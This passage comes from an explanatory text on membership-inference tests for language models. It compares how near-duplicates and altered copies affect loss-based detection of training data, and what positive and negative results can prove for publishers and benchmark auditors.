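Duan and colleagues found what looks like the opposite. They took texts from Pythia's training data, replaced 1, 10 or 25 tokens in each with random ones, and ran the membership tests on the altered copies. At a cut-off that flagged 10 percent of ordinary unseen texts, the test using only Pythia's loss flagged none of the copies. A test that also used a second model's loss flagged very few, even when only one token had changed. When they instead replaced 5 percent of the tokens with words of similar meaning, the two tests flagged 2 to 8 percent of the copies at the same cut-off.

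These tests would also have missed most of the unaltered training texts, since they barely separated seen texts from unseen ones. Surprisingly, the altered copies scored as less familiar than texts the model had never seen. The size of this effect is hard to explain when only one token is changed. If the random token's loss is 10 units higher than the correct token's, the average loss over 200 tokens rises by only 0.05.

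The two studies differ in whether the altered text was used for testing or training. Duan and colleagues took existing Pythia models, which had trained on the clean texts, and tested them on damaged copies, where the out-of-place tokens raised the loss. Liu and colleagues trained on natural near-duplicates and tested the untouched article, which had no out-of-place tokens and whose shared wording had become easier to predict. The strength of the training also differed. Pythia trained on its texts roughly once in a huge collection, often long before the end of training, while the news articles belonged to a small collection that the model had only just finished training on.

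A newspaper that tests its own clean article may get a false alarm because the model trained on a syndicated version. If the newspaper tests a badly scanned copy instead, the scanning errors may hide that the model trained on the clean article.

### What a positive result supports

A positive result from a well-calibrated loss test is evidence that the model was trained on the article or a near-duplicate of it. In the news experiment, plain loss had an AUC of 0.98 for detecting whether the near-duplicates had been in the training data. When they had been, its AUC for detecting the article itself was 0.75.

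Evidence that a model was exposed to the family is enough for someone checking a benchmark, because a near-duplicate of a test question in the training data can inflate the score much as the question itself would. A publisher needs more evidence to prove that a developer copied an article from its own website rather than from a site that reprinted it. Liu and colleagues recommend that testers report error rates for all four worlds and give no verdict on the exact text when they can't rule out near-duplicates. Proof would then have to come from the training data, signed records of its contents, or the website's logs.

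A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one. The paraphrases in the news experiment mostly escaped detection, although semantic duplicates raised test scores considerably in some of the fine-tuning experiments. A developer could exploit this by paraphrasing the training data. Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ertan and colleagues which found that doing so weakens the best membership tests while leaving the model about as useful.
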